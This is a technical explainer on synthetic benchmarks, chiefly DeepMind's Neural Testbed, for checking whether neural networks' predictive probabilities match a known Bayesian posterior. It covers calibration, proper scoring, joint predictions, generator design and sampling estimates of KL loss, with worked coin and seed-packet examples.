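# Testing Whether Neural Networks Learn Calibrated Beliefs: Synthetic Environments with a Known Prior

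## What a synthetic belief test is and why it needs a known prior

A synthetic belief test checks whether a neural network is as sure of its predictions as it has reason to be. A network trained to sort inputs into classes normally outputs a probability for each class, and anyone who acts on those probabilities would like to know whether to treat the network's 70% as 70%. Real-world data offer no direct way to check, because nobody knows the right probabilities. The test therefore uses artificial data. A program draws a rule at random, uses it to generate a limited number of labelled examples, trains the network on them, and compares the network's probabilities on new inputs with those given by the rule. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) presents an open-source benchmark of this kind, built at the AI laboratory DeepMind.

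### Environment, prior, posterior

Researchers call the rule the environment. It gives the probability of each label for every possible input, and it stays fixed for one round of the test. Because it gives only probabilities, the same input can be labeled "yes" one time and "no" the next. The program draws environments from a known distribution, called the prior. The agent is the system under test, which consists of a network, its training procedure and its way of producing probabilities.

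Suppose a merchant sells seed in unmarked packets. Half of the packets are good, and every seed in them sprouts. The other half are poor, and each seed in them sprouts with probability 0.5. The packet is the environment, the half-and-half split is the prior, and whether a seed sprouts is the label. This example has no input. A gardener sows two seeds from one packet and both sprout. The likelihood, or the probability of the data given an environment, is 1 for a good packet and 0.25 for a poor one. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood, which gives 0.5 and 0.125, and rescales the products to sum to one. The gardener should now believe the packet is good with probability 0.8 and poor with probability 0.2.

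That pair of numbers is the exact posterior. To predict the third seed, the gardener averages over the posterior: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. This average is the predictive distribution, and the posterior agent is an ideal agent that always answers with it. No agent limited to the same data scores better on average.

If the third seed fails, the posterior probability that the packet is poor rises to 1, because only a poor packet can produce a failure. The predicted probability that the fourth seed will germinate falls from 0.9 to 0.5. This forecast is as uncertain as possible, even though there is nothing left to learn about the packet. All the remaining uncertainty comes from noise (aleatoric uncertainty), and none comes from lack of data (epistemic uncertainty).

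No definition of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is universally accepted, as Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They define the aleatoric part as the loss a predictor would still expect if it knew the true function, and the epistemic part as any loss beyond that. Some of the epistemic part is unavoidable because a small sample is consistent with several functions. The rest is the distance between the actual prediction and the best average over those functions, and it is the part attributable to the predictor.

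With two kinds of packet, Bayes' rule takes a line of arithmetic. In the Neural Testbed, the environment is itself a random neural network, and the exact posterior is infeasible to compute. Osband and colleagues therefore describe the problem as computational, since an agent with unlimited computing time could work out the posterior and real agents approximate that calculation more or less well. An agent's belief, in this setting, is its distribution over possible environments after training. The test assesses this belief only through the agent's predictions, so one can rank methods without first settling whether each of them counts as "Bayesian".

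### The test loop

One round of the test runs as follows.

1. Draw an environment from the prior.
2. Draw T inputs and let the environment label each of them at random, according to its probabilities. These T pairs are the training set.
3. Train a fresh copy of the agent on the training set.
4. Draw new inputs, collect the agent's probabilities for their labels, and compare them with the environment's.
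5. Discard everything and return to step 1.

The final score is an average over many rounds. The Neural Testbed uses the KL loss, which is the average log ratio between the probability the environment assigns to the test labels and the probability the agent assigns to them.

Statisticians have used a similar loop since at least 2006 to test software for Bayesian inference. In simulation-based calibration, as *Posterior SBC* (2025) describes it, the tester draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, runs the software on the data, and checks whether the parameters the software returns follow the same distribution as the ones that generated the data. The version for neural networks requires only predictions from the agent, since many networks have no explicit posterior.

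### Calibration and proper scores

People usually first check whether a network's probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% probability happen. Calibration is useful, but it is a much weaker property than it sounds. Anyone can estimate it on ordinary data by grouping predictions with similar probabilities and counting how often the events in each group happen.

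Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate the weakness of calibration with a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster announces 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another announces 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first distinguishes rainy days from dry ones. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, explains the general reason with a worked example. A predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the base rate puts every case into a single group. The event's frequency in that group is the base rate, so the predictor is calibrated.

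*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates, among other things, a world of academic peer review in which 24.1% of submissions succeed. A model that answers 24.1% for every submission is calibrated, even though one of the submissions has a true acceptance probability of 86%.

On finite samples, an uninformed predictor that always gives the base rate can have a lower calibration error than an honest one under existing measures, according to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025). With the common measure that sorts predictions into groups, this happens because an honest forecaster's predictions are spread over many small groups, each with its own sampling error, while the constant forecaster's all fall into one large group. *Posterior SBC* describes the same problem in simulation-based calibration. Checks that look only at parameters cannot detect software that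 ignores the data and returns the prior, so the tester has to include the data in the comparison.

Proper scoring rules close this gap. A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the outcome's true distribution, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), is strictly proper. It gives the two rain forecasters 0 and 0.25. Foster and Hart split it exactly into a calibration part and a "refinement" part, which is the variance of the weather among days that received the same forecast. Their two forecasters' scores differ only in the refinement part.

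Log loss, another strictly proper rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Dai and colleagues point out that if a predictor always outputs the base rate, its expected log loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by exactly the mutual information between input and label. Mutual information measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the label.

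### What ordinary datasets cannot supply

Log loss on a real test set is often good enough for ranking two networks, but it mixes the agent's error with the noise of the task. If the true probability of the correct label is 0.7 at every input, even a perfect agent has a log loss of about 0.61. A network that scores 0.65 on this task is close to perfect, but the same score would be poor on a task where a perfect agent scores 0.2. Calculating the perfect agent's score requires the true probabilities. A real dataset typically has only one observed label for each input, as Dai and colleagues point out, and a single "yes" is compatible with any probability above zero.

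Some datasets include many human labels for each item, such as CIFAR-10H for images and ChaosNLI for pairs of sentences. These labels help, but the probabilities they give are still estimates from a finite number of annotators and can depend on the annotation protocol. With fifty annotators and a true probability of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.065, which is enough to hide the difference between two decent models.

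Other researchers avoid the problem by using proxy tasks, such as checking whether a network's uncertainty rises on inputs unlike its training data. Wizgall and colleagues accept such tests when the proxy task is itself the goal. But the tests are weak evidence that the uncertainty estimate is right, because a wrong estimate can do well on the proxy task and even a perfect one may not solve it.

Fixed test sets also lead to overfitting, a familiar problem in machine learning. Researchers repeatedly adjust their methods against the same few thousand examples and end up fitting the quirks of those examples. Osband and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons to specify a benchmark by a probabilistic model, which can generate as many fresh problems as needed. Fresh samples prevent overfitting to a particular dataset, but researchers can still overfit their methods to the generator.

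The test needs a known prior over environments as well as known true probabilities. If an experimenter tested every agent on a single environment with exact probabilities, the winner would be the agent that happened to have those probabilities built in, whatever it did with the data. Wizgall and colleagues make this point about error measured against one fixed truth. The error can be tiny in a region with hardly any data merely because the predictor got lucky there, and nothing in the sample could have revealed that.

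The seed packet example shows how a prior deals with this. After two seeds have sprouted, the posterior agent gives the third a 90% chance, and a bolder agent gives it 99%. In four cases out of five the packet is good, the third seed sprouts, and the bolder agent has the lower log loss, 0.01 against 0.11. In the remaining fifth the packet is poor, and the bolder agent's expected loss is higher, 2.31 against 1.20. Averaged over packets, the bolder agent's expected loss is 0.47, compared with 0.33 for the posterior agent. A test on a single packet would therefore most likely have favored the wrong agent. Judging whether 90% was the right degree of confidence requires considering all the packets that could have produced those two seedlings and knowing how common each kind is.

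A second gardener, who assumes that only one packet in ten is good, will apply Bayes' rule correctly and arrive at about 65% for the third seed. She will score worse than the posterior agent only because her starting assumption differs from the merchant's practice. A belief test measures agreement with the posterior that follows from the test's own prior, and there is no neutral prior against which to check that prior.

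### Two coins with the same odds

Even when the truth is known, the choice of which predictions to test matters. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with two coins. The first is known to be fair. The second either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal chances, and nobody has yet seen which. For a single flip, the right prediction is 50% heads for both coins. This is a marginal prediction, the probability of one label for one input. A joint prediction gives the probability of a whole set of labels at once. For two flips of the fair coin, each of the four possible sequences has a probability of 25%, while for the second coin, two heads and two tails each have a probability of 50%.

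| Coin | Heads on one flip | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bias 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The 50% probability comes entirely from noise for the fair coin and entirely from lack of data for the other coin. An agent that confused these two sources of uncertainty would still get full marks on a test that scores one label at a time.

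The confusion matters when there are decisions to make. Suppose a player gets ten flips, may choose a coin each time, and wants as many heads as possible. Always flipping the fair coin yields five heads on average. A better plan is to flip the unknown coin once, stay with it if it shows heads, and otherwise switch to the fair one, which yields 7.25 heads on average. A player who knew only the marginal predictions for the two coins would have no reason to choose this plan.

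The gap widens with the number of labels predicted together, called the order, τ. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two agents predicting coin flips. The first believes that each flip independently lands heads with probability 2/3. The second believes that the coin either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3. They agree on a single flip, but for ten tails in a row the first gives a probability of 1 in 59,049 and the second gives 1 in 3. The paper explains why this also happens beyond coins. Labels are independent given the environment, but when the environment is unknown, each label is evidence about it and therefore about all the other labels. Joint predictions capture this dependence, which marginal predictions leave out.

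*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) gives a version of the example with images. A network has to predict whether a random person would call a drawing a rabbit or a duck, and it outputs 50%. The drawing may divide people, or the network may have been trained on too few drawings. To distinguish these cases, we can ask the network to jointly predict the labels that two different people would give the same drawing. If the drawing is ambiguous, the two people will often disagree. If the network only lacks data, its joint prediction should put most of the probability on the two people agreeing, whether on rabbit or duck.

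### Retraining on each environment, or training across many

In the loop above, as in the work of Osband and colleagues, each round trains a new network from random weights on T examples, then discards the trained weights. The agent is not given the prior, so the assumptions it applies to a small dataset come from its architecture, its initial weights and the penalties in its training. In practice some information about the prior still reaches the agents, because Osband and colleagues tuned each agent's settings on the testbed's own score, and the networks that generate the labels have the same shape as the basic agent.

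One can also train a single network across many environments. Each training example is a small dataset from a newly drawn environment, followed by a new input whose label the network must predict. After training, the weights stay frozen, and the network makes predictions in an unfamiliar environment directly from examples in its input, which is called in-context learning. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) develops this idea under the name "prior-data fitted networks" and uses "inference" to mean handling a new dataset rather than training the network. According to *Position* (2025), the compute-intensive training happens only once for a given prior.

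A network trained in this way learns the prior from frequencies in its training data. Across millions of seed packets, for example, the third seed sprouts 90% of the time when the first two have sprouted. The network only has to learn this frequency, which equals the posterior agent's prediction, and doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule explicitly. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives the general proof that, for any fixed set of examples and any new input, the prediction that minimises average log loss over environments is the exact posterior's prediction. The result assumes unlimited data and capacity, so experiments are needed to determine whether a particular architecture gets close to it. The paper's claim is about the function the network computes, and it explicitly makes no claim about a posterior over the network's weights.

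If a network retrained on each environment scores poorly, it may have used the data badly, or it may have started with sensible assumptions that did not match the generator's. Mismatched assumptions do not explain a poor score from a network trained on thousands of environments drawn from the same prior used in the test, so such a score suggests a problem with the architecture or the training. This network's good scores apply only to that prior, and the proof gives no guarantee for environments drawn from a different one.

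## Building the generator: prior, inputs, noise and amount of data

The first step in building a generator is to choose what kind of rule it will draw. With simple rules, we can calculate exactly what an agent should believe after training. Random neural networks are closer to the problems people use deep learning for, but they make that exact calculation infeasible. The next step is to choose the inputs, the label noise and the size of the training set. A bad choice of any of these can make good and poor agents score alike.

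### Environments with an exact posterior

A bag of coins is about the simplest family of environments. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which each input identifies one of M coins, and each coin has its own probability of heads, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips of a coin, the posterior for its bias is a Beta distribution, and the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). An agent that has seen two heads in three flips should therefore predict heads with probability 0.6. The drawback is that the coins are independent, so flips of one carry no information about the others. This leaves out generalization across inputs, which is the reason people use neural networks.

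In linear regression, the label depends on the input. It is a number, a weighted sum of the input's features plus Gaussian noise, and the environment is the set of weights. For a single weight with prior N(0, s²) and noise of variance σ², the posterior is also Gaussian. Its precision, which is one over its variance, equals 1/s² + Σx²/σ², and its mean is Σxy/σ² divided by that precision. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) uses s² = 3 and σ² = 0.8 with 100 features. With one weight and those values, observing y = 2 at x = 1 moves the mean from 0 to 1.58 and shrinks the variance from 3 to 0.63. Every quantity in the paper's experiment has a formula, so the only random error in the results comes from the choice of environments.

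A Gaussian process does the same for curves. It is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel sets how closely the values at neighbouring inputs agree. Conditioning on T observations requires solving a system of T linear equations. Reason and colleagues draw functions this way and measure how far approximations that need less computation are from the exact posterior. An approximation that summarises 24 observations by ten points is off by 0.47 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) per test input. With all 24 points, the distance falls to 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

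Resolution like that requires a formula. *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Briglia and Mariani, 2026) had none that covered all its cases, so it used random samples from the true model as the reference throughout. Its benchmark scores predictions of one variable given the values of some others in Bayesian networks, which are graphs where each variable's distribution depends on a few others. Sampling error in the reference puts a floor under every measured error. On discrete graphs with ten variables, even exact inference methods have a total variation distance of about 0.06, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. With 50 or more variables, the floor is about 0.08. The benchmark therefore can't show how close the best methods come to the exact answer.

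An exact posterior also helps with debugging. If an agent beats the posterior agent by more than chance, either the scoring code has a bug or the agent has seen information it should not have. This check alone justifies running a coin or regression family through the scoring code, whatever the main test uses.

These formulas cover coins, and numerical labels with Gaussian noise. When the label is a class that depends on features, even logistic regression has no closed-form posterior. Osband and colleagues avoid this problem in a logistic-regression experiment by giving the agents no training data. The posterior then equals the prior, so an agent that samples its weights from the prior predicts optimally.

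A more serious objection to closed-form families is that a benchmark restricted to them can favour methods that do poorly on other data. In Briglia and Mariani's comparison, a standard method that assumes linear relations and Gaussian noise is the most accurate on large networks that fit those assumptions. On data whose distributions have several peaks, a neural network with a more flexible output has between a third and 60% of that method's error. More data does not help the linear method, whose fit on held-out data is the same with 65,536 training rows as with 4,096.

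### Random networks as environments

Osband and colleagues used a random neural network as the environment in the Neural Testbed because they wanted a process that was "maximally simple and canonical in the deep learning world". A given network's label probabilities are easy to compute, so the tester can score every agent against the true environment. But the posterior agent's score is unavailable, so the tester can rank the agents but cannot say how far the best one is from ideal.

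Reason and colleagues found a partial way around this in a testbed modelled on the Neural Testbed. For each environment, they draw 8,192 further networks from the generator, weight each by the probability it gives to the 24 training labels, and predict with the weighted average. This is exact Bayesian inference for a prior that contains only those 8,192 networks, and approximate inference for the full prior. The approximation seems good, with predictions on average 0.171 nats from the truth. A transformer trained on many tasks from the same generator reaches 0.168, which is indistinguishable given standard errors of 0.003, and the other seven models range from 0.27 to 0.48.

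The trick works only for small training sets. Since 8,192 is 2¹³, thirteen fully informative yes-or-no labels are enough to eliminate all but one network in the bank. After a thousand informative labels, probably none of the 8,192 would fit the data well, and nearly all the weight in the average would go to whichever network was least wrong.

### The Neural Testbed's settings

Each input in the Neural Testbed is a pair of independent standard normal numbers, N(0, I), and each label is one of two classes. The environment is a network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Its weights come from Xavier initialisation, a common method that scales random weights to the layer sizes so that signals neither grow nor shrink as they pass through the network. Osband and colleagues make one change to this method, drawing the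 first layer's biases from N(0, 1/2).

The random biases in the first layer let the boundaries between classes bend and lie anywhere in the plane. In a ReLU network without any biases, doubling the input would double the outputs, so the more likely class would depend only on the input's direction from the origin, and every boundary would be a straight ray starting there.

The network has two raw outputs, one for each class. The generator divides them by the temperature ρ and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each output and rescales the results into probabilities that sum to one. In their later paper, Osband and colleagues keep this design but increase the input dimension D.

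| Setting | Neural Testbed | Later extension |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension D | 2 | 2, 10, 100 |
| Temperature ρ | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Training examples T | 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1000 | D, 10D, 100D, 1000D |
| Random problems per setting | 10 | 5 |
| Problems in total | 210 | 180 |

With two-dimensional inputs, one can plot an environment next to an agent's predictions and compare them. Such inputs also require little computation. Evaluating the basic network agent on the whole original testbed takes less than three hours on a single processor core.

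Ten problems per setting is a small sample for estimating an average over the prior, which needs many environments to be precise. Osband and colleagues draw 1,000 test samples for each problem, but these only make the measurement on that one environment more precise. Pooling all 21 settings helps, but a comparison within a single setting uses only ten environments. Reason and colleagues use 1,000 environments in their version.

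The code from Osband and colleagues is public but ageing. In early 2026 its GitHub repository had 81 commits and no numbered release, and its instructions listed Python 3.7 as the tested version. The setup file fixes TensorFlow at version 2.8.0, from 2022, but leaves open the version of JAX, the library that does most of the computing. A fresh installation can end up with incompatible versions, so anyone publishing results from the code should record the commit and library versions.

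### From raw outputs to a label

Suppose the network's raw outputs for some input are 0.30 for class A and 0.10 for class B. The probability of A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.20/ρ)), which depends on the outputs only through their difference, 0.20. The generator can draw a label by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and assigning A if the number is below that probability.

| Temperature ρ | Gap divided by ρ | Probability of A | Label |
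|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.999999998 | A |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.881 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.599 | B |

The same network, input and random number give a different label at the highest temperature. The usual Xavier formula gives the gap between the outputs a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 across networks and inputs. Someone who knew the network exactly would therefore predict about 99% of labels correctly at the lowest temperature, 93% at the middle one and 73% at the highest.

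At ρ = 0.01, nearly all of an agent's mistakes come from lack of data. This setting is the closest to standard machine learning datasets. Osband and colleagues treat such datasets as the low-temperature limit. They reason that a plain network classifies held-out examples with high accuracy, which would be impossible if the labels were very random. At ρ = 0.5, a single label is weak evidence, and an agent does well only if it gives little weight to a single B among many As.

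Anyone writing their own generator should check whether it multiplies or divides by the temperature ρ. The printed formula in the logistic-regression experiment of Osband and colleagues multiplies by ρ, but the text describes ρ = 0.01 as a setting with a strong signal, which is correct only if the code divides by ρ.

### How much data, and where

The Neural Testbed's training sets range from one example to a thousand, roughly tripling in size at each step. After one example, the correct belief is still close to the prior, and after a thousand, there is little left to learn about most of the input plane. Osband and colleagues remark that 100 examples may already be plenty in two dimensions. An agent therefore most needs to express doubt on the small sets, while the large sets check that it becomes confident when it should.

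The number of training inputs needs to increase with the input dimension. With 1,000 training inputs in two dimensions, a typical new input has a neighbour about 0.06 away. In 100 dimensions, the nearest of 1,000 training inputs is about 11 away, while the typical distance between any two inputs is 14, so almost every new input is far from the training data. If the extension had kept the old list of sizes, all its 100-dimensional problems would have had too little data to test whether an agent ever becomes sure.

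The rule T = λD, with λ from 1 to 1,000, is a reasonable compromise. A linear function in D dimensions has D unknown weights, so this rule keeps the number of examples per weight constant. The first layer of the random network also grows in proportion to D. The rule does not keep inputs equally close together as D grows, because that would take a number of examples exponential in D, and the largest training set in the extension already has 100,000.

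Osband and colleagues also have direct evidence that how much data counts as "little" depends on the input dimension. They compare two ensembles, groups of separately trained networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. The ensembles differ only in that one has prior functions, fixed random networks added to the trained ones so that members disagree where data are scarce. In two dimensions, prior functions help only with training sets of about 30 examples or fewer. As the dimension rises, they also help with increasingly large training sets.

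One training schedule doesn't suit every problem when the sizes vary this widely. Osband and colleagues let most of their agents train for five times as many steps at λ = 1,000 and for a fifth as many at λ = 1. Otherwise the comparison would partly have measured which agent's default schedule suited the size of the data.

The Neural Testbed draws training and test inputs from the same normal distribution, so regions without data arise only by chance or at the edges. Reason and colleagues create such a region on purpose. Their inputs come from four clusters, only three of which supply training data. The test inputs come from the remaining cluster and one of those three. This guarantees that every environment has test inputs about which the network should be uncertain, even when there is a lot of training data. However, the tester has to decide how much of the test to devote to the empty region,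 a decision the Neural Testbed doesn't require.

### Faults in the generator and their signs

Too much noise is the easiest fault to detect. If the Neural Testbed used ρ = 5, the true probabilities would hardly differ from 50%, and a predictor that always answered 50% would have an average KL loss of only about 0.003. Agents would tie because they could hardly improve on that loss. The tester can calculate this predictor's loss from the generator alone, before training any agent, to estimate how much agents could improve on it.

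The task can also be too simple. A random network can be nearly linear over the region where the inputs fall, and then logistic regression does as well as deep learning. Osband and colleagues check for this by running uniform guessing, logistic regression and a tuned network with two hidden layers on growing amounts of data, and find that the simple methods do not solve the testbed. The check needs the larger training sets, because three examples are too few to tell a curved boundary from a straight one.

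The prior can also match the network under test, which is a harder fault to see. This happens with the Neural Testbed's basic agent. Other agents get more help. Osband and colleagues document that the software passes each agent some "prior knowledge" with the training data, and several agents use the temperature it includes to set how strongly training penalises large weights. The ensemble with prior functions gets the most help, because Osband and colleagues sample those functions from the generator itself.

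Matching the generator to the agents' architecture makes mismatched assumptions a less likely reason for a poor score, but a good score may then be partly due to the match. Osband and colleagues give this match as one possible explanation for why none of the specialised methods clearly beat the basic network on single labels, contrary to what other benchmarks had found. Their other explanation is that they did not tune for calibration error. One can test whether the match affects the results by changing the width or activation function of the generating network, leaving the agents as they are, and seeing whether the ranking holds.

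Random networks can also be lopsided, with one class almost absent. Every agent then scores well, even one that always predicts the common class. The Neural Testbed's published procedure has no step to prevent this. Reason and colleagues use three classes and shift the network's outputs so that each class has an average probability of one third over a grid of inputs. Because a class can still be rare on the test inputs, they also discard any environment in which some class has an average probability below 0.1 on those inputs. They kept 1,000 of 1,160 draws.

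Discarding draws changes the prior, even though the code that draws the networks stays the same. The effect can be large. In the seed packet example from the previous section, every seed in a good packet sprouts, so a filter that requires a probability of at least 0.1 for both outcomes removes all the good packets and leaves only poor ones. After two sprouted seeds, the right forecast for the third is now 0.5, and a gardener who still forecasts 0.9 has an expected log loss of 1.20 instead of 0.69. Reason and colleagues use a much milder filter, which removes about 14% of draws. But they mention no matching filter for the 8,192 networks in their reference, so those networks may follow a slightly different prior from the environments.

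Some filters do not have this effect. Suppose the tester keeps only the rounds in which both seeds sprouted. Four fifths of the remaining packets are good, as the gardener calculated, because the filter used only what she could see. A filter that depends only on the training set changes which training sets appear, but not the right belief given each one. If a filter depends on the true probabilities, it has to count as part of the prior. The tester should then apply it to any reference agent and to the tasks used to train an in-context network, and should report how many draws it removed.

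## Scoring an agent's beliefs against the truth

The Neural Testbed scores agents by their KL loss of order τ. The environment generates labels for τ test inputs, and the true probability of all those labels together, p, is the product of their individual probabilities under the environment. The agent's joint prediction assigns the same labels probability q. The loss is the average of log(p/q) over environments, training sets, test inputs and labels. An agent that knew the environment exactly would score zero, but even a perfect learner usually scores above zero because a finite training set rarely determines which environment produced it.

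### The part of the loss that no agent can remove

To see how much of a loss comes from lack of data, let r be the probability that the posterior agent gives to the test labels. Then

log(p/q) = log(p/r) + log(r/q).

The first term on the right does not contain q, so its average is the same for every agent. Osband and colleagues identify this average as the mutual information between the test labels and the environment, given the training data and the test inputs. It measures how much learning the environment would improve the predictions of someone who already has the training data.

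The second term depends on the agent. Given only the training data, the test labels follow the posterior agent's probabilities, so the average of log(r/q) is a KL divergence. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the agent's predictions match the posterior agent's exactly. This step assumes that the agent has no information about the environment beyond the training data, an assumption Wen and colleagues state explicitly.

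Ordinary log loss has one more part, the noise in the labels. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) writes out all three parts and calls the agent's part "inferential error". *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026), which is about time series, uses only two parts in its breakdown. It groups noise and missing information as irreducible because a forecaster with a fixed set of information can reduce neither.

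Papers that use the same symbol for the loss measure it from different baselines. Wen and colleagues measure KL divergence from the posterior agent's prediction, so a perfect learner scores zero. The Neural Testbed measures it from the true environment, because measuring it from the posterior agent's prediction requires the exact posterior. The two versions differ by a constant, so they rank agents identically, but the ratios between agents' losses differ. For example, an agent can have twice the posterior agent's loss in the Testbed's version, but that ratio is undefined in Wen and colleagues' version because the posterior agent's loss is zero.

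### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, both equally likely beforehand, and the training data are a single flip that came up heads. The prior times the likelihood is 0.4 for the 0.8 coin and 0.1 for the 0.2 coin, so the posterior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The posterior agent assigns a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 to heads on the next flip, and 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.52 to heads on both of the next two flips.

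A second agent also gives each flip a 0.68 probability of heads but treats the flips as independent, so its probability of two heads is 0.68², or about 0.46.

| Next two flips | If the bias is 0.8 | If the bias is 0.2 | Posterior agent | Independent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.462 |
| Heads, tails | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.218 |
| Tails, heads | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.218 |
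| Tails, tails | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.102 |

For one flip (τ = 1), the posterior agent's loss depends on which coin it is.

- If the bias is 0.8, the loss is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.68) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.32) = 0.036 nats.
- If the bias is 0.2, the loss is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.68) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.32) = 0.488 nats.

Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.126. The independent agent has the same loss, since its prediction for one flip is the same. (If the training flip had been tails, everything would be mirrored and the losses would not change.)

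For two flips, the mixed sequences add nothing to the posterior agent's loss, because it gives each its true probability of 0.16. The other two sequences contribute 0.64 ln(0.64/0.52) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.16) = 0.077 for the 0.8 coin and 0.04 ln(0.04/0.52) + 0.64 ln(0.64/0.16) = 0.785 for the other coin, with a weighted average of 0.219. The independent agent's loss doubles to 0.253. The difference of 0.034 is the independent agent's distance from the posterior agent, and it arises entirely because the independent agent ignores that the first flip is evidence about the second.

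A third agent is overconfident and treats the 0.8 bias as certain. It loses nothing when the bias is 0.8. A fifth of the time the bias is 0.2, and the agent loses 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.832 nats per flip. Its average loss is therefore 0.166 nats for one flip and 0.333 for two.

A fourth agent learns nothing from the training flip and reports the prior. Its losses are 0.193 on single flips and 0.319 on pairs of flips. The overconfident agent does better than this agent on single flips but worse on pairs.

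The gaps widen at higher orders. The posterior agent's loss never exceeds 0.500 nats, because all it has left to learn is which coin it has, and that is the entropy of its belief about the coin. The independent agent's loss grows by 0.126 nats with every flip and reaches 1.26 at τ = 10. Wen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the distance between an agent's predictions and the posterior agent's approaches the KL divergence between their two distributions over environments as τ grows. They advise against using that divergence directly as a score. It is infinite for any agent that rules out a possible environment, and an ensemble, as a finite set of networks, rules out nearly all of them.

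The posterior agent's loss is 0.193 on the first flip and 0.126 on the second, and it averages 0.092 on the third. Over many flips, the total loss approaches ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is the information needed to tell two equally likely coins apart. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) proves that, in general, an optimal learner's total error equals the total information it has acquired about the environment.

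### Estimating the loss by sampling

In the Neural Testbed there are too many possible environments to add up by hand, so Osband and colleagues estimate the loss by sampling.

1. Draw an environment and a training set, and train the agent.
2. Draw τ test inputs with labels, and multiply the environment's probabilities for the labels to get p.
3. Draw M models from the agent's belief. For each model, multiply its probabilities for the τ labels. The average of the M products is q.
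4. Record log(p/q). Repeat steps 2 and 3 for N test sets, then repeat the whole procedure for J problems and average.

For each setting of the generator, the Testbed uses J = 10, N = 1,000 and M = 1,000. In an ensemble, each model is one of the member networks. With a single ordinary network, every model is that same network.

Step 3 multiplies each model's label probabilities together before averaging across models. Reversing the order would give the posterior agent 0.46 for two heads instead of 0.52, and would score every agent as if it treated labels as independent. The program would still run without any visible error.

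Step 3 also has a small systematic error. The average of M products is correct on average, but its logarithm tends to be too low, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm by more than an equal overestimate raises it. By a Taylor expansion, the average shortfall is about c²/(2M), where c is the standard deviation of the products divided by their mean. The loss contains −log q, so this shortfall makes the loss too high.

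In the coin example with two flips, c is 0.46 for two heads, 1.5 for two tails and zero for the mixed sequences. With M = 10, the formula gives an average error of 0.024 nats, and an exact calculation gives 0.028. The posterior agent's measured loss would then be about 0.247 instead of 0.219. The independent agent would still score 0.253, because all its models are identical and c is zero, so using ten models would hide most of the posterior agent's advantage. With M = 1,000, the error is 0.0002 nats.

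This error counts against agents whose models disagree, so it partly cancels the credit that a joint score should give them. It can still be large at M = 1,000 when labels are nearly noise-free and τ is high. Suppose only one model in a thousand fits all the test labels and the others assign those labels almost no probability. Then 1,000 draws have a 37% chance of missing that model, in which case the formula no longer applies. A tester can double M and see whether the loss changes. For an ensemble with a few dozen members, averaging over all of them is better because it removes the sampling error.

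### Count problems, not labels

The 10,000 log ratios for each setting come from only ten environments, so they are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses the same issue in tests of language models, where questions often come in groups. If results within a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation, and a standard error that ignores the grouping is too small.

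In the coin example, treating test flips as independent makes the standard error much too small. The posterior agent's average loss on single flips is close to 0.036 in four fifths of problems and close to 0.488 in the rest. With 10,000 test flips from ten problems, assuming independence gives a standard error of 0.005, but the correct figure is 0.057, nearly half the loss being measured. Raising the number of flips, N, to a million would leave it at 0.057, while raising the number of problems, J, to 1,000 would cut it to 0.006. The simplest correct method is to average the loss within each problem, take the standard deviation of those averages, and divide by √J.

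Testers should also run the agents they compare on the same problems and apply this method to the differences, which cancels some of the chance variation between problems. With ten problems, this cuts the standard error of the difference between the posterior and overconfident agents on single flips from 0.120 to 0.048. The true difference is 0.040, so testers would still need about 58 problems for it to reach two standard errors.

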